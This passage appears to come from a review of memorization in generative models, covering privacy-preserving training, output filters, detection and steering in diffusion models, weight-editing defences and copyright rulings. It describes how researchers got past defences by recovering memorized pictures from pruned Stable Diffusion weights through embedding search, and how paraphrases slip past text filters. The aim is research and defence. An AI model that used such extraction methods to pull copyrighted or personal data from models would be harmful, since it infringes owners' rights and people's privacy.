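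VaultGemma's developers tested about a million training passages with 50-token prefixes and found no memorization, even when they allowed an edit distance of 10%. They did find it in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma also learned less from its training data, which probably contributes to this result. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the largest GPT-2. Its developers consider it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

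Private training has worked less well for image diffusion models. When the researchers who attacked Stable Diffusion applied DP-SGD to their CIFAR-10 models, training failed every time, even with a very weak guarantee (ε around 50). In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), a diffusion model trained privately from scratch on animal faces produced no recognisable faces. Results improved greatly when private training started from a model trained without privacy on blurred pictures, but this method protects only the details that blurring removes.

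The random noise in the diffusion loss is part of the problem. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) explains that diffusion models are normally trained with many updates on small batches to reduce the effect of this noise, but each DP-SGD update uses up some of the privacy budget. One remedy is to average the loss over several draws of noise for each image before clipping, which makes the gradient steadier without using more of the budget.

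According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a more practical approach is to pretrain the model on public images without privacy protection, then use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private ones. Training on compressed images reduces the computation further. But the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* makes the same objection to private fine-tuning of language models, since the model may already have memorized personal information that people posted online.

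### Filtering and steering text

GitHub Copilot's filter blocks suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter filter, MemFree, which works during generation. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a stored ten-token sequence. If so, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses another.

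The stored sequences go into a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but occasionally gives a false match. For the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training set, the filter took up 40.5 gigabytes with every sequence included and 1.6 gigabytes without those that occurred only once.

MemFree makes GPT-Neo's output much less similar to the training text, but many near-copies remain. A model forced to change one token in ten may swap "and" for "&", misspell a word or add a space, then continue the passage. On average, the continuations of memorized prompts still had a BLEU score of about 0.6 against the original, where 1 means identical. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that paraphrases and small edits can get past such blocklists. A filter that tolerates small differences would catch more near-copies but also block more new text.

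He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid the need for a list of protected text. They run two models together: a strong one that may have memorized copyrighted work, and a small "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The next token comes from a blend of the two:

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^(1 − w) × p_strong(token)^w

For each token, the program makes w as large as it can while keeping the blend's KL divergence from the safe model within that token's budget.

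Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the strong model gives the memorized one a probability of 99% while the safe model gives it 1%. With w = 0.5, the blend gives it 50% and uses 1.6 units of budget. On ordinary text, the two models' predictions are mostly similar, so the program uses little of the budget and keeps the rest for later. On a memorized passage, the predictions differ at token after token, and the budget soon runs out. The program also starts with a smaller budget if the strong model gives the prompt an unusually high probability.

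On passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one, while staying close to the strong model in fluency and factual accuracy. Generation took about 1.1 times as long with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters.

The paper also proves that the total divergence stays within the budget, but how much this limits copying depends on the budget's size. If the safe model assigns a passage a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the total budget is 20 units, the guarantee alone still allows a probability of about 22%. The experiments are therefore better evidence of protection than the proof, unless the budget is very small.

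### Catching a copied image before it is finished

A text filter such as MemFree acts only after the model has written the start of a copied passage. An image diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, and its early predictions show roughly what the finished picture will look like. A program can therefore detect a likely copy and steer the model away from it before the picture is complete.

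Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Broken Memories* that Stable Diffusion 1.4's memorized pictures often come out damaged, with over-sharpened edges or broken textures. They trace this to guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a memorized caption. The resulting changes are too large for the default sampler, which combines several earlier steps and so carries any overshoot into later steps. With the DDIM sampler, the finished pictures can look normal, but the steps that produce them are still abnormal.

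To detect this, the researchers measured the usual size of the change at each step on just 50 ordinary prompts. For a new picture, they compute

score at step t = |size of change − usual size| / usual variation

where the usual variation is the standard deviation. If the change and the model's estimate of the finished picture are both abnormal, the program scales the estimate back to its usual size and continues. It applies stricter limits to stronger cases.

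On 500 memorized prompts, none of the corrected pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to the original. The correction added about 0.01 seconds to a generation time of 1.74 seconds, while one older method took 50 seconds per picture. But SSCD can miss template copies, so some copying may have gone undetected.

The detector alone is a smaller advance than its headline AUC of over 0.999 suggests, because that figure uses eight pictures per prompt. With one picture, it detected about 90% of the memorized prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, roughly the same as Wen and colleagues' earlier test.

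Checking at every step also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 18 checks had an independent 5% chance of one, 60% of ordinary pictures would trigger at least one. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) solved this with a version of the conformal test. They trained a small network to score each partly denoised picture, using only the steps so far. They then recorded the highest score that each of 383 ordinary pictures reached at any step, and set the threshold at the 365th lowest of those scores. A new ordinary picture then has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing it.

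In tests with two different signals, the detector caught over 99% of the memorized pictures, with measured false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 5.0%. In one example, it raised the alarm at step 8 of 18. The simpler method of splitting the 5% evenly among the steps caught nearly as many pictures, but usually later.

These results come from a small model trained on CIFAR-10 without captions, and the researchers left out ambiguous pictures (SSCD similarity between 0.5 and 0.9). Even a 5% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance in a large service. If one picture in 1,000 were a copy, about 50 of every 51 alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only steers the model toward a different picture, but not if it blocks the user's request.

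### Redirecting the image

Zhao and colleagues redirect the picture by changing the guidance formula. Their method, GUARD, makes three predictions of the noise at every step and combines them:

prediction = without caption + s × (safer − without caption) − r × (captioned − without caption)

The last term pushes the picture away from what the caption would normally produce, and the middle term pulls it towards a safer version. The program makes the safer version by finding words or padding positions that receive unusually high attention from the network and reducing their influence. These positions vary between prompts, so a fixed rule, such as always suppressing the padding, can miss them.

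The table shows the average SSCD similarity between generated and training pictures for prompts that triggered strong copying. The researchers tuned every method for low similarity but limited how far the generated picture could depart from the prompt.

| Method | SD 1.4, exact copies | SD 1.4, template copies | SD 2, template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random words added to the prompt | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
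| Prompt embedding adjusted (Wen and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Fixed changes to attention | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Starting noise adjusted | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GUARD | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Several methods stop exact copies, but template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4 stay close to 0.5 or above with every method. How the methods rank also depends on tuning. Huang and colleagues report that adjusting the prompt embedding leaves many copies, but it does well here.

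Steering an image away from the training picture can also steer it away from what the user asked for. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to limit this by spreading attention across neighbouring words before strengthening the whole caption. With moderate spreading, a word that had all the attention keeps about 40% of it. Doubling the weight of every word then raises that to 80%, so the caption as a whole has more influence but the original trigger is still weaker than before. The padding after the caption gets a tenth of its usual weight.

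On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one setting produced the same similarity (0.23) as a method that adjusts the starting noise, and its images matched the prompt slightly better. It needs no extra runs of the denoising network.

### Switching off a defence and editing the weights

Filters and changes to sampling work well for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because every request has to pass through them. But they leave the weights unchanged, so the memorized material is available again to anyone who downloads the weights and uses an ordinary sampler, or runs Llama without the safe model beside it. Open models therefore need a defence that changes the weights.

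Two papers from 2024 seemed to offer a defence that takes little compute. *Finding NeMo* identifies neurons that respond unusually strongly to memorized captions and disables them, and describes this as a permanent fix. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* uses a pruning method called Wanda to remove individual weights, and reports that extraction attacks on the edited models fail.

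In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) showed that both methods mostly hide memorized pictures rather than remove them from the model. They searched directly for embeddings, the lists of numbers that the text encoder normally produces from captions, instead of trying other captions. They started from the original caption's embedding and adjusted it for 50 steps to lower the edited model's loss on the memorized picture. The table shows the share of memorized pictures that the edited models could still reproduce in at least one of ten attempts.

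| Model | Edit | Original caption | Searched embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Because the search uses the picture itself, it could write the picture into the input, much as "Repeat after me" puts a passage into a prompt. To rule this out, the researchers ran the same search on pictures that the model had not memorized. Almost none were reproduced after 50 steps, and reproducing an arbitrary picture took more than 500. The memorized pictures must therefore still have been in the weights. This shows that the edits failed to erase the pictures, but it doesn't show how easily a stranger could recover them, because an attacker needs to have the picture already to run this search.

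The edits failed because no small group of weights holds a given picture. For one memorized picture, the researchers started the search from 100 random embeddings, and every one led to a copy. These embeddings were far apart and activated the network in different ways, so the pruning methods picked different weights to remove depending on the embedding. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% erased the pictures but badly damaged the model's other output.

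Fine-tuning the whole denoising network worked better. The researchers repeatedly searched for embeddings that triggered a memorized picture and trained the model to produce similar but different pictures from them. They mixed in ordinary training pictures to preserve quality. After five passes, the same search recovered 2% of the memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% from Stable Diffusion 2, and the image quality of Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved slightly. Fine-tuning with LoRA did not work, and methods designed to erase whole concepts, such as an artist's style, left at least 97% of the pictures recoverable.

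In *Unconsciously Forget*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prune the newer FLUX models without a list of what to remove, keeping only the parts needed for 256 neutral prompts. GPT-4o detected copyrighted content in 69% of the pictures that the original FLUX schnell made from anime prompts, 30% after medium pruning and 16% after strong pruning. Strong pruning also noticeably reduced quality. The test measures recognizable characters, not copies of particular training pictures, and the researchers did not search for other inputs that might bring the characters back.

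Language models have a similar problem, since chat training hid ChatGPT's memorized text without removing it. Zhao and colleagues also cite several studies in which material a model had supposedly unlearned reappeared.

Full retraining against embeddings found by search is the most convincing defence so far for image models, but the developer must already know which pictures the model has memorized. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested it mainly with the kind of search used in training, so a different search might recover more. It also can't fix weights that are already public, because anyone who downloaded the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 still has the memorized pictures.

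## Whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it

A filter can stop a model from outputting a memorized work, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Courts applying copyright law therefore have to decide whether the weights are a copy of the work. If they are, a company could infringe copyright by making or distributing the model, even if no user sees the work in an output.

Extraction can be evidence of two kinds of infringement, because the output may be an unlawful copy and also suggests that the model contains one. The *New York Times* used it as evidence of both when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe how GPT-4, given the opening of a *Times* article, continued it with hundreds of words that differed from the original in only a few places. The newspaper argued that the weights hold retrievable copies of its articles, and it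 asked the court to order the GPT models destroyed. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the system with unusual prompts.

### Why a model might count as a copy

The US Copyright Act defines copies as objects "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that this definition depends on what an object can do. A disc is a copy of a film because a player can show the film from it, and a lower-resolution version in a different file format is still a copy. By the same reasoning, a model is a copy of any work it has memorized, however the weights encode it.

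The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains the works it can reproduce by describing an imaginary lawsuit against a toothpick company. He argued that a sufficiently contrived way of measuring a toothpick and translating the result into English could produce that day's *New York Times*. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the text would then come from the measuring procedure, which is the equivalent of the prompt. When ChatGPT continues an article past the end of the prompt, the new text has to come from the model. Extraction is also informative because it usually fails. For example, the search for embeddings on Stable Diffusion quickly recovered memorized pictures but almost no others.

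The Act's definition also covers methods of reproduction "now known or later developed", so a model could be a copy of a work that nobody yet knows how to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such a model to the papyrus scrolls buried by Vesuvius in 79 CE, which have always held their texts, though scholars have only recently begun to read them with scanners and machine learning.

A copy can still be lawful if the work is out of copyright, the owner has licensed it, or the copying is fair use, a flexible US exception to copyright. US courts have often applied this exception to copies inside a computer system that never reach users. Cooper and Grimmelmann think fair use is a better defense of a model than the claim that it doesn't reproduce the works it has memorized, and they stress that the technical facts don't determine the legal result.

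The thresholds that researchers use don't settle the legal question either. One US court found that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed the copyright in the film, while another refused to protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". In a photograph, copyright covers the photographer's choices, such as lighting and framing. Stable Diffusion's portrait of Ann Graham Lotz most obviously resembles the original in her face and hair, which the photographer didn't create, so a tiny pixel distance proves memorization but doesn't show how much of the protected part the model copied.

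### How easily someone can extract the work

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to use a narrower test and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. A language model's weights store statistical relationships that might or might not produce the work on a given attempt, and whether that makes them a copy is a new question for copyright law. Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or earlier cases. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

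On this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it regenerated from the first few words, but not of *Sandman Slim*. Passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that would take 10²¹ attempts to produce would fail, even though they passed the matched comparison for memorization. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz would pass easily, since prompting with her name is enough to produce it.

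In harder cases, the answer depends on who is extracting the work. Someone who has the weights can use beam search and try millions of times, while a chatbot user can't. A researcher who supplies half of a book as prompts can recover passages that someone who doesn't know the book would never find. A court would have to decide whose ability to extract the work matters, and how many attempts extraction can take and still count as straightforward. Working out how many attempts a work takes would be easier for text than for pictures from Stable Diffusion.

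US courts have generally rejected the claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of every work in its training data. According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts have not yet faced the narrower question of whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Two European courts addressed that question within a week of each other in November 2025.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. By the time the High Court of Justice decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It also gave up its claim over copied outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

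The remaining claim was about importing and distributing the model. UK law prohibits a business from importing an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this definition because training them involved copying its pictures. It did not argue that the weights contained any of those pictures.

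Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to training images. According to an agreed technical document, a network can use part of its weights to memorize individual pictures, mainly because of duplicates in the training data. But the judge, Joanna Smith, found no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's works.

She also accepted a calculation from one of the experts, Professor Brox. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes, so the model can't store all its training images. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't rule out the model storing a few of them. A hundred photographs at 100 kilobytes each would take up 10 megabytes, about 0.3% of the size of the weights.

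The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only for the short time it held the work. She concluded that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", so it made no difference that Stability had copied the pictures to train the model.

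Under this reasoning, a claimant who can prove that a model memorized a particular photograph could still argue that the weights contain a copy, an argument Getty never made. The court would then have to decide whether weights can "store" a picture when no identifiable part of them holds it.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with versions of Getty's watermarks. These watermarks are weak evidence of memorization as researchers use the term, since a model can learn a watermark from thousands of different photographs without copying any one of them.

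The same judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" in a further ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (16 December 2025). She called it a new and important question on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2026 that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal that week (*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). The High Court's ruling stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

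Even a win for Getty might have a limited effect. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that Stability distributed weights in the UK only for the downloadable version. The web version ran on servers abroad, so presumably nobody imported those weights into the UK.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known German song lyrics. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple queries. On 11 November, the court largely agreed with GEMA, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It granted an injunction and upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

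The court found that the lyrics' presence in the model was an infringement in itself, separate from the infringement in ChatGPT's outputs, as the law blog TechnoLlama explains in *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. This is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that a model is a copy of what it has memorized, although the court was applying German law. The evidence would probably also satisfy Lemley and Cooper's narrower test, because simple queries produced the lyrics.

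German law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works for automated analysis. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court did not apply this exception to the memorization or the outputs.

The ruling is difficult to comply with. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognized that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still required them to prevent further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, internal rules, licences and retraining. A filter would affect only the outputs, so if the memorized lyrics in the weights are themselves an infringement, OpenAI would need a licence or a model that no longer contains them. In the English case, by contrast, blocking a few prompts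 was enough for Getty to drop its claim over outputs.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court also mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice is due to clarify the relevant EU law. An adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but that is a separate question from whether the weights are a copy.

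### ANI v OpenAI

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI over the training of its models and ChatGPT's outputs, and asked for a temporary injunction while the case continued. The Delhi High Court gave its judgment on this request on 24 July 2026 (*ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC*, 2026), and the judge, Amit Bansal, refused the injunction. Geist (2026) emphasizes in *From CCH to ChatGPT* that the 135-page decision is expressly not a final ruling.

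According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the judge provisionally found that storing articles during training engaged ANI's right to control reproduction, but that India's fair dealing exception covered this storage. The judge considered separately whether the purpose of the storage qualified and whether the storage was fair. BananaIP adds that the judge treated temporary storage for training as private use and research, since the law does not expressly exclude commercial use.

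ANI's claim over outputs failed for lack of evidence. ANI had submitted articles published after the models' training cutoffs, which the models could not have memorized. Researchers testing for memorization use such text only as a control. ChatGPT's responses also mostly restated the articles' facts in different words.

The judge left the question of memorization for trial. ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which helped persuade him that money could compensate the agency if it won.

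### How much depends on the medium

The evidence in the GEMA, ANI and Getty lawsuits explains their results better than whether the model produces text or images. GEMA and ANI both sued OpenAI over language models, but their results so far are very different. GEMA showed that the system reproduced particular lyrics, whereas ANI relied on articles that the models had never seen. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stored none of its pictures.

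The courts also ruled on different acts. The English court considered the import of weights trained abroad, the German court the lasting presence of lyrics in a model, and the Indian court the temporary storage of articles during training. Even with equally strong evidence, differences in the law could lead to different outcomes. ANI might prove at trial that a model memorized its articles and still lose if the Indian court extends fair dealing to memorized text. The Munich court refused to apply the German exception to memorized lyrics.

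The size comparison that the English judge accepted also applies to language models. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, at about four characters each, come to roughly 60 terabytes of text. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The text is more than 400 times as large as the weights, yet the model can reproduce a whole novel.

The medium probably affects how easily a claimant can gather evidence. A user can ask a language model for a song's lyrics by title, and popular lyrics are more likely to be memorized because they appear on many websites. A photograph often has no title that would serve as a prompt, and in the 2023 attack on Stable Diffusion, even captions from the training data rarely produced a copy.

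A picture library has an advantage over an ordinary attacker because it already holds the captions and the originals. A company like Getty could use Webster's one-step test for memorized captions to shortlist its own photographs, generate images from the highest-scoring captions, and compare them with the originals. Any near-exact match would give a court the evidence of memorization that was missing in the London case.
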